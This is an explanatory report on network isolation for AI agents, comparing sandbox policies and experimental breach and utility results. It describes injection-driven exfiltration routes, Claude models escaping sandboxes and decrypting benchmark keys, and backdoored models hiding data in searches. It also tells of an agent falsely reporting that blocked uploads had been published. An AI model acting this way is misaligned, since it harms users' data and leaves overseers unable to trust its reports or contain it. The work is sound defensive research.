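# Network isolation for AI agents and its measured effect on security and task completion

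## What network isolation removes, and what counts as a breach

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web client. Companies use agents to fix bugs, install software and file reports, and much of that work involves the internet. The tools usually run in a sandbox, an environment whose operating system limits what the programs inside it can read, write and reach. Network traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress. Under network isolation, the tools have no outbound route, so programs can still compute and write files but cannot send anything out of the sandbox. This protects the operator against a range of harms but prevents the agent from doing work that needs the connection.

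*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to upload a status report to a service its operator has approved. An attacker has planted an instruction in material the agent reads, such as a README file, to also send the project's environment file, which contains a secret. Planted text that an agent reads and then follows as an instruction is called a prompt injection, and delivering private data to a party not entitled to it is called exfiltration. The case is difficult because the report and the secret go to the same address.

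### How an agent reaches the network

An agent's model doesn't execute anything itself. OpenAI's *Shell* documentation describes the usual loop, in which the model outputs a command, a runtime executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which outputs the next command. An agent therefore has the network access of whatever program executes its tool calls, and there are usually several such programs with different privileges.

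Shell commands give an agent its widest access to the network. A single line can call curl, a program that sends web requests, or start a script that launches other programs. The application around the model can inspect a command before running it, but cannot track what a subprocess does after it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as a reason to enforce limits in the operating system, beneath the application. Package installers such as pip and npm are also shell commands. Much ordinary programming depends on them, but they bring code written by strangers onto the machine.

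An agent's web tools often run outside the environment where its shell commands run. On Anthropic's hosted agent platform, search and page fetching run on the company's own servers, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default searches a stored index of the web while its shell commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An agent whose shell has no network access can therefore still read web pages, including pages with planted instructions. Connectors, which link an agent to a mailbox, a database or an issue tracker, are a more serious case of the same problem. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that connectors on the user's machine run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and that the list of domains for shell commands does not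 limit the page-fetching tool.

Unless the model runs on the operator's own hardware, the agent sends text to the model's provider on every turn. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, prompts and the files that Claude reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox. Engineers can keep the program that talks to the model outside the sandbox and run only its commands inside, or they can put the whole agent inside and allow connections to the provider's address. For Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. It later moved the program that talks to the model outside, because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed at startup.

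Data can leak through the connection left open to the model's provider, as a case in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows. A file in a Cowork user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude read other files there and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy, which relayed and checked outgoing traffic, allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list of permitted hosts. So even a very short list may give an attacker a way to take data out. "Isolated" describes the agent's tools, and the model's provider still receives a great deal of data.

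### Four policies, and host mediation

Under open access, code in the sandbox can send any request to nearly any host. A blocklist may exclude some hosts, as on Anthropic's hosted platform, but it does not limit what the agent does on the others. No component examines the requests.

A domain allowlist blocks all egress except to named hosts. Claude Code's version gives a sandboxed command no direct connection and points it to a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the requested hostname with the list. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can check only the hostname, which the sandboxed program supplies. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns of domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host when it connects but reaches a different host behind it. A broad entry such as github.com is a more ordinary weakness, since an attacker can have an account there too. Programs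 that ignore the proxy settings, including plain ssh and most database drivers, fail even when their host is on the list.

Egress filtering checks more than the destination of each request. The crudest filters check only the request's method. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for retrieving information, and blocks POST, the usual method for uploads. In the running example, that rule would block both the attack and the status report. It would not stop a secret from being sent in the address of a GET request. Finer rules require the proxy to decrypt the traffic, read it and encrypt it again, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate.

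NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, written for the company's sandboxing software, distinguishes rules based only on the host, port and calling program from rules that also cover the method and path of each request. Rules can also check credentials. Anthropic closed the Cowork leak with a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. Rules about methods, paths or tokens don't stop a secret from being sent in the body of a request that complies with them.

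When there is no network route, the enforcing component has almost nothing to check. The container has networking switched off, or the virtual machine has no network device, so every connection fails regardless of what it carries. Domain name lookups also fail, which matters because a lookup can carry data out. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups wherever some network access remains.

Where host mediation falls on this scale depends on how strictly requests are approved. The sandbox has no network route, but a trusted program outside it sends approved requests on the agent's behalf. In Singh and Srinivasa's set-up, the agent submits a structured request with a service name and a body, and the program that runs the experiment delivers it. The component that approves requests has access to the body, but in the basic version it checks only the service name, so the secret gets out even though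 the sandbox is as tight as before. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a stricter mediator for git, the version-control program. It checks, among other things, that the agent is pushing to the configured branch, and only then attaches the real credential, which never enters the sandbox.

Mediation and an allowlist can be hard to distinguish in practice. Anthropic also describes a container with no network whose only link to the outside is a socket to a proxy on the host. If that proxy relays anything addressed to a listed domain, the container effectively has an allowlist, even though it has no network route of its own. It is safer to classify a set-up by what can get out than by how it is connected.

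The table below shows what happens in the running example under each arrangement, assuming the agent obeys the planted instruction and the attacker's own server isn't on any list.

| Policy | What the enforcing component can read | Status report | Secret sent to the approved service | Secret sent to the attacker's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Nothing; there is no check | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
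| Domain allowlist | Hostname | Arrives | Arrives | Stays inside, barring tricks such as domain fronting |
| Egress filtering | Hostname plus method, path, credentials or body, depending on the rules | Arrives if the rules permit uploads | Stays inside only if a rule covers the body | Stays inside |
| No route | The attempted connection | Does not arrive | Stays inside | Stays inside |
| No route, with host mediation | The whole structured request | Arrives | Stays inside only if the mediator checks the body | Stays inside |

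### Where the harm comes from

Researchers have studied injected instructions more than any other source. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The issue includes an instruction to run a short script to reproduce a bug, which looks like part of the task, but the script sends the latest commit to an outside server. Current models resist these attacks fairly well. On a benchmark from the red-teaming firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

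That resistance largely disappears when the malicious text comes from the user. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an external address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure doesn't show how often such attacks work in general. But the cause of the failure is more general, because defences inside the model depend on detecting a conflict between what the user wants and instructions in other text, and here the instruction came from the user.

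An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker present. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a job, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. The company says that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Singh and Srinivasa exclude deliberate subversion by the model from their study, so their results are not evidence about it.

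A missing route works the same way in all three cases. Unlike some defences, it does not depend on recognising an attack or guessing anyone's intent, which is its main advantage over them.

### Harms that need a way out

Exfiltration needs an outbound route. So do unwanted actions on outside systems, such as posting data, submitting forms or creating accounts, and remote shells, in which a program on the victim's machine connects out to the attacker and takes commands. Fetching hostile code also needs a route, but here isolation protects less than it seems to, because the code may already be in the repository or may arrive before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version, for example, runs its set-up scripts with full internet access before handing control to the agent.

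Without a network, an agent can still delete everything in the workspace or slip a flaw into the code it is editing. If file permissions allow, it can also write to files that other programs run automatically, such as a shell's start-up file or the hooks that many coding agents execute on certain events. NVIDIA's security team considers blocking such writes mandatory alongside egress controls, partly because hooks often run outside the sandbox, where a planted hook may later have network access. Anthropic similarly argues that network isolation is incomplete without file isolation, since a compromised agent could use the files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

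The restrictive sandbox in Singh and Srinivasa's main runs cuts network access and makes protected files read-only, so a low rate of harm under it is the joint effect of both controls.

### Breach rate and the two kinds of utility

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the practice of scoring attacks and useful work on the same tasks. Most earlier benchmarks tested agents without attackers, or injections without realistic multi-step tool use. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated applications to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. The designers avoided using a language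 model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

In 2024 the best models solved under 66% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Those scores are now outdated, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still uses AgentDojo, which has grown to over 900 pairings. *StepGuard* (2026) adds AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them. AgentDojo can't measure the effect of network isolation, because its tools only read and change objects in a simulation. No email is actually sent, so cutting the tools off from the network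 would not change any score.

Breach rate is the share of runs in which an unauthorised effect occurred, so attempts that the sandbox stopped do not count. In each run, Singh and Srinivasa plant a new canary, a unique fake secret whose arrival anywhere proves a leak. They also set up two local servers to receive requests, one authorised and one not. Their main experiments record harm if the canary reaches either server, if anything contacts the unauthorised one, or if a protected file appears or changes. AgentDojo's "targeted attack success rate" is narrower because it counts only cases in which the attacker achieved their specific goal.

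Benign utility is the share of tasks completed when no attack is present. In the running example, it falls when the agent cannot send the status report. Utility under attack is the share of legitimate tasks completed in runs that also contain an attack, but its definition varies. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent solved the user's task without any adversarial side effects. Singh and Srinivasa count every run in which the agent completed the task, even if it also did harm. An agent that sends the status report with the secret inside it therefore succeeds only under Singh and Srinivasa's definition. In their 110-run pilot, all 70 attack runs passed the utility check, but 11 of those runs did harm, so AgentDojo's rule would have credited at most 59.

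## What a simple model predicts about the trade-off

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, also wrote the best-known version of the argument for cutting outbound access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal private data from an agent that has access to it, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a README as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which part has authority. Anyone who gets text into that sequence may be able to choose the agent's next action.

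In the running example, the environment file is the private data, the README is the untrusted content and the upload is the way out. The theft requires all three. Without a network route, the secret stays in the sandbox even if the agent follows the planted instruction. Willison has since called the way out by far the easiest element to restrict without making an agent much less useful. Removing the untrusted content instead would miss some leaks. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained backdoored models that hid users' details in ordinary-looking search requests without needing planted text to trigger them.

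The trifecta describes data theft, though, and leaves out the local damage an agent can do without a network. When Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions in 2026, it found a small number aimed at stealing data and others that told an agent to delete every file on the user's machine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline partly inspired by the trifecta, widens the third element to include changing state as well as communicating externally. It recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of the three properties per session. Under that rule, an agent without a network still has the third property if it can write to important files.

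### Two formulas

Let U_open be the share of tasks an agent completes with open access, n the share of tasks that need the network, and s the share of those networked tasks that preloaded material can serve. Preloaded material might be packages that an engineer installs before the agent starts, or a saved copy of some documentation. Isolation costs the agent the networked tasks that nothing preloaded can serve, which make up n(1 − s) of the total:

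Utility without a network = U_open × (1 − n(1 − s))

The breach rate applies to runs that contain an attack. B_local is the share of those runs in which the agent does harm inside the sandbox, and B_outbound is the share in which the only harm depends on getting something out. A run with both kinds of harm belongs under B_local, because isolation would not make it safe. Finally, r is the share of outbound attacks that can use a path the policy permits:

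Breach rate = B_local + r × B_outbound

Under open access r is 1, and under full isolation it is 0. Allowlists, filters and host mediation fall somewhere between.

Much of the disagreement about isolation is over the size of n(1 − s). McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, accepts that thorough egress controls can avoid the trifecta entirely, but says that a strict allowlist conflicts directly with usefulness because an agent that has to do research or call new services can't work through one. Duffield (2026), in *Escaping the Trifecta*, gives the example of an agent that picks up bug tickets and proposes fixes. Such problems are hard to solve without production data and, when an outside system is involved, without looking things up on the web. For that agent n is high, and s is low because nobody knows beforehand what it will need to look up.

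The breach formula also helps interpret experiments. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger set of runs, 12 of 36 attacks did harm under open access, 6 by disclosing the secret and 6 by changing protected files. Setting r to 0 removes the disclosures but leaves the 6 runs that changed files. No attacks did harm in their restrictive sandbox, because its read-only files also lowered B_local.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent completes 80% of its tasks with open access, 30% of the tasks need the network, and preloaded material can serve two thirds of those. Isolation then eliminates a tenth of the agent's successes, and utility falls to 0.80 × (1 − 0.30 × 1/3), or 72%. Suppose also that 6% of attacked runs end in local harm and another 6% in outbound harm. Isolation then halves the breach rate, from 12% to 6%.

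### Pricing the trade

To compare an eight-point loss in utility with a six-point drop in breach rate, an operator has to put both in money. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 task in 1,000 is attacked, a breach costs $100,000 and a completed task is worth $50. Isolation prevents a breach in 6% of attacked tasks, so it saves 0.001 × 0.06 × $100,000, or $6 per task. It costs 0.08 × $50, or $4 per task, so the operator gains a net $2 per task.

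If only 1 task in 10,000 faces an attack, the saving drops to $0.60 while the cost stays at $4, and isolation is not worth it. The break-even rate is 1 attack in 1,500 tasks. If a breach cost $1 million instead of $100,000, isolation would be worthwhile even at 1 attack in 10,000 tasks.

The attack rate is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion archived web pages and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of them, about 1 page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent reading random pages would encounter planted instructions in about 1 in every 1,000 tasks if it read 124 pages per task, or 1 in every 10,000 if it read 12. Many of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content, detect AI crawlers or improve someone's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues tested the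 instructions on 13 models summarising pages, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

For casual browsing, then, even 1 in 10,000 may overestimate the rate of serious attacks. But an attacker who wants a particular company's keys will write to its issue tracker or support inbox, where the agent is sure to look. The background rate is also rising. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were crude.

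Willison objects to reasoning about security this way, arguing that if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, an adversary will find that 1%. The objection is strong where the attacker can try repeatedly. At the example's outbound rate of 6%, someone with 50 independent tries succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. An average attack rate describes the risk from stray injections on web pages much better than the risk from an attacker determined to steal data. Against that attacker, the main advantage of isolation is that more tries don't help.

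### Where the assumptions fail

The utility formula assumes that the agent is as good at networked tasks as at other tasks. If the agent would have completed only half of the networked tasks that isolation rules out, the loss in the example is 5 points instead of 8, and the cost falls to $2.50 per task. If it would have completed all of them, the cost is $5 per task.

The risk of attack also depends on network use. An agent that browses meets more planted text than one that edits local files, so the tasks that isolation rules out may be the most dangerous ones. Cutting the network can also stop hostile text and code from reaching the agent, unless its search tool runs outside the isolated environment. This lowers B_local, and the formula does not account for that reduction.

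Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, because they make the breach rate depend on who is attacking. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents up to 320 tries at hijacking a model through the output of one of its tools. The most resistant model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted them in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 tries and in 66% through all 320. When they ran on weaker Gemini models, it resisted them in every scenario through 150 tries. The planted goals were harmless tool calls, and Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures should not be used as breach rates for a product.

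Full isolation holds r at 0 against all of these attackers, so their extra skill can only raise B_local. Under an allowlist, extra skill also raises r, because a careful attacker chooses a destination from the list. Willison has collected several cases of this. Google's coding tool Antigravity shipped with a default allowlist that included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address and record the requests that arrive. Salesforce's agent allowed images from an expired domain, which security researchers registered and used to receive customer data. In both cases, a test in which the attacker used only an unlisted server would have given r = 0.

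Even "full isolation" may not justify setting r = 0, because the connection to the model's provider can be a way out, as it was in the Cowork leak. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test system that restricts this connection. A relay forwards only requests for the model's output by default and adds the credentials itself, so the agent cannot use the provider's file storage or web search to get around the block.

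Data can also leave after the run has ended. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email its own user without approval, and those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere. When the user opened the message, loading the image sent data to the attacker. An isolated agent could put the same kind of link in a report, and a breach count that stops when the sandbox closes would miss any resulting leak.

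On the utility side, estimating n from the usual way of doing each task can overestimate it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) examined 89 command-line tasks and found that 36 of the reference solutions need the network, which suggests an n of about 40%. Yet when they imposed an allowlist of 205 domains, its network rules alone made only one task impossible. For the other tasks, a solver could get an equivalent package or file from a host on the list. Full isolation would remove those substitutes unless someone had preloaded them.

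Using substitutes takes extra work, but the formula counts a slow success the same as a fast one. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested, which also restricted files and privileges, successful runs used 26% more tokens than the same agents needed without restrictions. If isolation raised the running cost of every task by that much, the increase would cancel the example's $2 gain once a task cost more than about $7.70 to run without isolation.

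An agent that is good at working around obstacles affects both formulas. It completes tasks counted as lost in n(1 − s), perhaps by building a missing tool from source, so the utility loss is smaller than predicted. It can also get around security rules. In one attack on Antigravity, the agent's file tools were blocked from opening a file of secrets, so the agent printed the contents with a shell command. A missing network route is harder to get around than a rule in one tool, but r stays at 0 only if the agent can't find a route that the engineers overlooked.

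### Why the figure changes with the task mix

A statement such as "isolation reduces utility by 10%" depends on the n and s of the test behind it. Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox, equally strict in both tests, cut benign utility to 6 of 8 runs on a task set where a quarter of the tasks need an upload, and to 12 of 24 where half do. Both results match the formula with s = 0.

The illustrative table below uses the same agent, attacks and prices as the worked example and changes only the tasks and the preparation. The last column gives the attack rate above which isolation saves more than it costs.

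| Task mix | n | s | Utility without a network | Cost per task | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edits in a well-stocked container | 5% | 2/3 | 78.7% | $0.67 | 1 in 9,000 |
| The worked example | 30% | 2/3 | 72% | $4 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same tasks with nothing preloaded | 30% | 0 | 56% | $12 | 1 in 500 |
| Mostly web research | 90% | 0 | 8% | $36 | 1 in 167 |

The security benefit varies just as much. In the example, isolation halves the breach rate only because local and outbound harm are equally common. If the rates were 2% for local harm and 10% for outbound harm, isolation would remove five sixths of the breaches. It would remove none if attackers only wanted to damage the workspace.

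Preparation is the part an operator can change most easily. In the worked example, raising s by ten points saves $1.20 per task. The order of work also matters. Meta suggests that an agent could browse first, without access to private systems, and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening them. This would let the agent do its reading without being able to send out what it sees later. Text planted during browsing would remain in its context and could still cause local harm.

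An operator who can tell in advance which tasks need a live connection can isolate only the others. In the example, those are the 90% of tasks that either never use the network or can rely on preloaded material, so isolating them doesn't reduce the number of tasks completed. If attacks are spread evenly across tasks, this also keeps 90% of the saving, or $5.40 per task, compared with a net gain of $2 from isolating everything. At 1 attack in 10,000 tasks, it still saves $0.54, while isolating everything loses money. An allowlist or a mediator would have to protect the remaining 10%, and if those tasks attract most of the attacks, much of the saving disappears.

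## Experiments that measure harm and useful work together

If the simple model is right, isolating an agent blocks only the tasks that need a live connection and the harms that need an outbound one. Testing this requires running the same agent on the same tasks under different policies and recording both harm and completed work. Singh and Srinivasa did this for the widest set of arrangements, including host mediation. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fewer arrangements but changed only one security setting at a time, which makes the effect of the network setting easier to identify.

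### The agent, the tasks and the evidence

The agent in Singh and Srinivasa's experiments used an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, running on a local machine. It had five tools for listing, reading and writing files, running shell commands, and sending a web request to one of two named services. The policy approved only one of the services. Each run lasted at most ten model turns, and the agent's general instructions contained nothing about security controls.

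The pilot had seven attack tasks and four benign ones, and a larger set had 18 attack tasks and 12 benign ones. Each task ran twice under each of five configurations, for a total of 110 runs in the pilot and 300 in the larger set. The planted text appeared in a README, a contributing guide, release instructions, a shell script or a simulated tool result, and was often written to look like ordinary procedure. One contributing guide, for example, described sending the environment file's contents to the approved service as a routine step in publishing a status note.

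Every configuration let the agent read the secret. Agents often have a good reason to read configuration files, and a ban on reading would have made every control look better than it was. To detect harm, Singh and Srinivasa checked receipts of the requests that reached their two local servers and compared the files before and after each run. They did not treat a log entry recording a blocked call as proof that the secret had not leaked.

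Singh and Srinivasa fixed the tasks and the scoring before these runs began, but they had already used the tasks in earlier experiments. They also wrote the attacks by hand, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. So the counts describe how these configurations handle a known set of situations, but they don't estimate breach rates for real agents.

### Five configurations

The baseline, B0, had no controls. B1 added a guard, a program that checked each tool call the model proposed before the agent carried it out. The guard refused writes to a protected directory, requests to the unapproved service, and shell commands that matched a few suspicious patterns. It did not check the contents of requests to the approved service.

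B2 replaced the guard with a restrictive sandbox, a container with networking switched off and the protected directory mounted read-only. B3 used both the guard and the sandbox, and added host mediation, in which a program outside the container delivered any request the guard approved. B4 added a check to B3 that refused any request whose body contained a complete line from the environment file.

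| Configuration | Pilot: attacked runs with harm | Pilot: benign runs completed | Larger set: attacked runs with harm | Larger set: benign runs completed | Larger set: attacked runs that completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0: no controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 | 29/36 |
| B1: guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 | 26/36 |
| B2: sandbox without a network | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 | 24/36 |
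| B3: guard, sandbox and mediation | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 | 24/36 |
| B4: as B3, with line matching | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 | 23/36 |

### What isolation cost

In the larger set, all 12 benign runs that needed the network failed in the sandbox, and all 12 local ones succeeded. The pilot's two failures were both runs of its only upload task. The failure rates therefore depend on which tasks Singh and Srinivasa chose, and an operator can't use them to estimate how often a working agent needs the network.

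A networked task counted as complete only if a request reached the approved service, so no advance preparation could have let an isolated agent complete one. In a test where tasks involve installing packages or reading documentation, the agent could use preloaded copies, so isolation might reduce task completion less.

The success checks were also easy to pass. Most tested whether a file existed and wasn't empty, or whether a short phrase appeared, and none measured the quality of the work. In one of the pilot's attack tasks, the file already met the condition before the agent started. In every configuration of the pilot, the agent passed the check for the user's task in 14 out of 14 attacked runs, but this is weak evidence that it did good work under attack.

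The last column of the table shows that the sandbox lowered completion of the user's task from 29 to 24 of 36 attacked runs. This drop is weak evidence about the value of the network, because six of the 18 attack tasks counted as complete only if the agent changed a protected file, which the sandbox is meant to prevent. Across the five configurations, 54 attacked runs failed the completion check. In 28 of them, the agent had left such a file unchanged. Another 24 ran out of turns, and 2 produced a document without a required phrase.

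Blocking actions that weren't part of the task appears to have had little effect on task completion. In an earlier version of the pilot, the sandbox configuration blocked something in six attacked runs, and the agent completed the user's task in all six. The configuration also blocked the two benign uploads, and both of those runs failed.

### How much of the protection came from the network cut

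The sandbox also made protected files read-only, so blocking the network explains only part of the zero-harm result. Of the 7 harmful pilot runs without controls, 5 disclosed the secret and 2 changed protected files. Blocking the network can therefore account for at most 5 of the 7 harms prevented in the pilot, and at most 6 of 12 in the larger set.

Without controls, half of the attacked runs in the pilot and two thirds of those in the larger set did no harm. In the earlier version of the pilot, three of the seven attack scenarios never led to harm. When a scenario causes no harm without the sandbox, finding no harm with it is not evidence that the sandbox provides protection.

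The sandbox configurations also included prechecks, ordinary code that refused certain calls before they reached the container. In B2, the prechecks refused every request the agent made with its web tool, so the container's network setting affected only traffic from shell commands. The container would have blocked the web requests too, but these runs mostly tested the prechecks.

In a separate comparison, Singh and Srinivasa did 24 runs without the prechecks, half on a guard called SafeAgents and half in the OpenShell sandbox. NVIDIA says OpenShell allows outbound traffic only to approved destinations. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outbound request against the policy and opens the real connection itself, and that the sandbox has no other network path.

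Under a permissive OpenShell policy, the secret reached the approved service in both runs of the attack. Under a policy that denied all network access, the sandbox itself blocked the connection in both runs, so the secret did not get out. It also blocked both benign uploads. Two runs per case is very little data.

### Changing only the network setting

Zhu and colleagues provide larger and cleaner evidence on this point. They tested the built-in security settings of six coding agents, all running on the same model, GLM-5.2: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. For each setting, they ran the same tasks ten times with it on and ten times with it off, keeping the other security settings fixed.

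Two tasks tested network isolation. The agent had to repair a project's list of package versions in one and a summary produced by automated tests in the other. The attack was built into the project itself, so that installing a package or running the required checks could automatically contact an outside server and send it a canary. The model could trigger this just by doing its task, without obeying a planted instruction, so training it to resist injections would not have been enough.

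Turning isolation on cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% and lowered utility by 24.5 percentage points. These are percentages of individual checks, and each run has several checks, so they are not directly comparable with Singh and Srinivasa's counts of runs. With isolation on, the agents passed 162 fewer utility checks, 161 of which concerned network activity that the task required. The number of checks passed on the code itself fell from 437 to 436 out of 480.

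Both experiments therefore support the utility formula, at least for short coding tasks. Isolation prevented the work that needed the network and barely affected local work. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the reported loss implies about 660 checks per setting, of which 480 concerned local code. The other 180 or so, about 27%, depended on the network, and this share is close to the 24.5 points lost.

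The near-total fall in attack success is also partly due to the choice of attacks. Isolation does not prevent local harm, but the attacks in both tasks had to contact an outside server and did little or no harm locally. Zhu and colleagues count either a ban on outbound traffic or a domain allowlist as network isolation, depending on what the product offers. The size of the utility loss suggests that the tested settings blocked most of the services the tasks needed. An allowlist that included those services could have let the agents complete more of the work, but it would also have left the attacker more destinations to try.

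Zhu and colleagues tested each setting in the benchmark on its own tasks, with attacks that the setting could plausibly stop. Other settings appear to offer better trade-offs between security and utility. For instance, restricting the agent to a list of permitted commands cut attack success by 48.1 points and utility by only 1.5. But the attacks in that test relied on programs outside the list, and the legitimate work needed few such programs. The results don't show that a command list would have stopped the leaks in the two network tasks.

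### Getting the uploads back

In Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, host mediation restored every upload that the sandbox had blocked, but it also let secrets out again. In the pilot, 2 of 14 attacked runs sent the secret to the approved service, the same number as with the guard alone. In the larger set, the guard alone allowed 4 disclosures and 2 changes to protected files. With the sandbox and mediator added, the 4 disclosures still occurred but the file changes did not.

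When a mediator delivered requests, the sandbox still protected the files but did not prevent leaks through the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that permission to contact a destination should not count as permission to send it any particular content.

Line matching was the first attempt to close this gap. At the start of a run, the program records every line of the environment file that is at least eight characters long and isn't a comment. It then refuses any request whose body contains one of those lines. In the pilot, this stopped both leaks and allowed both uploads, so B4 matched the sandbox on harm and the baseline on useful work.

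The larger set exposed a weakness that Singh and Srinivasa had predicted. In both runs of one task, the agent sent the secret value without the label that precedes it in the file. The request contained no complete line from the file, so the mediator delivered it. In a separate 72-run study, encoded secrets got past the same check. The agent left out the label without being told to, so no attacker had to discover these gaps by trial and error.

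B4 is the best compromise in the table, with full benign utility and harm in 2 of 36 attacked runs. The harm figure warrants caution because both harmful runs came from one task, and anyone who knew the rule could write an attack that evades it. Isolation has no comparable weakness, but it achieves its result by blocking the status report as well.

### The OpenShell follow-up

The guard in the main experiments was a small set of rules that Singh and Srinivasa wrote, so a more capable guard might have caught the leaks. They tested this in 80 further runs with SafeAgents, this time with its scanner switched on. The scanner checks proposed calls for problems, blocks serious cases and can refer milder ones to a language model to judge. OpenShell provided the sandbox, with a policy that denied network access and made the workspace read-only except for the agent's results folder. The runs covered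 six attack tasks and two benign ones, each run twice under each of five configurations.

Twelve of the 60 attacked runs have no score because the judge did not return a readable verdict. SafeAgents blocked the calls in question, but Singh and Srinivasa did not count those runs as safe. The table gives the harm in the scored runs, then the total if every unscored run had done harm.

| Configuration | Harm in scored attacked runs | Unscored runs | Harm if all unscored runs were harmful | Benign runs completed |
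|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox, no guard | 10/12 | 0 | 10/12 | 4/4 |
| SafeAgents | 4/8 | 4 | 8/12 | 4/4 |
| OpenShell without a network | 0/12 | 0 | 0/12 | 2/4 |
| Both, no mediation | 0/9 | 3 | 3/12 | 2/4 |
| Both, with mediation | 2/7 | 5 | 7/12 | 4/4 |

The missing scores matter most for the last row, where the number of harmful runs could be anywhere from 2 to 7 out of 12. OpenShell on its own has no missing scores, and none of its 12 attacked runs ended in harm. As before, isolation made both runs of the upload task fail, but it didn't cause either run of the local task to fail.

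Singh and Srinivasa traced the judge's failures to a 256-token limit on its answers. The judge was the same small model as the agent, and it reached the limit before it had written a verdict. They raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and replayed the 18 calls that had reached the judge. It returned a readable verdict on each call and blocked them all. A replay can't show what the agent would have done next, so the 12 runs stay unscored. It also can't show how often the judge would block legitimate requests, because every replayed call came from an attacked run.

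In the two leaks under mediation, the agent sent the entire environment file in encoded form to the approved service. The scanner let each request through without consulting the judge, so a better judge would not have stopped either leak. The sandbox without mediation stopped this attack in both runs, but it also blocked the status report that was meant to go to the same service.

In one of the file attacks, the sandbox made up for a different weakness in the guard. The agent wrote to a protected file through an alias, a second name for the same file. SafeAgents alone allowed the write, but OpenShell's restrictive policy blocked it because the operating system applies the restriction to the file the program actually opens.

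### Approving the message as well as the address

If a destination rule is too loose and a search for known secrets is too easy to evade, a mediator can approve only messages known to be harmless. Singh and Srinivasa call this rule a publication contract. It is the strictest content filter in their study, and they tested it on one pair of tasks. In both, the agent had to publish a short status message with an encoded copy of a file attached. The file was a public one in the benign task and the environment file in the attack.

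The first version of the contract listed four exact strings that the agent could send to one address. It blocked the secret in both attacked runs, but it also blocked both benign messages, although each contained the right public file. It blocked them because the contract required a real line break between the two parts of the message, and the agent had typed the characters `\n` instead, which is also how the line break appeared in the README.

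The exact contract did no better than having no network. The two attacked runs caused no harm, but no uploads succeeded in the two benign runs. In the same test, open mediation delivered everything, including the secret. After each of the four refusals, the agent told its user that it had published the message, so an operator who relied on the agent's reports would not have known that all the useful work was lost.

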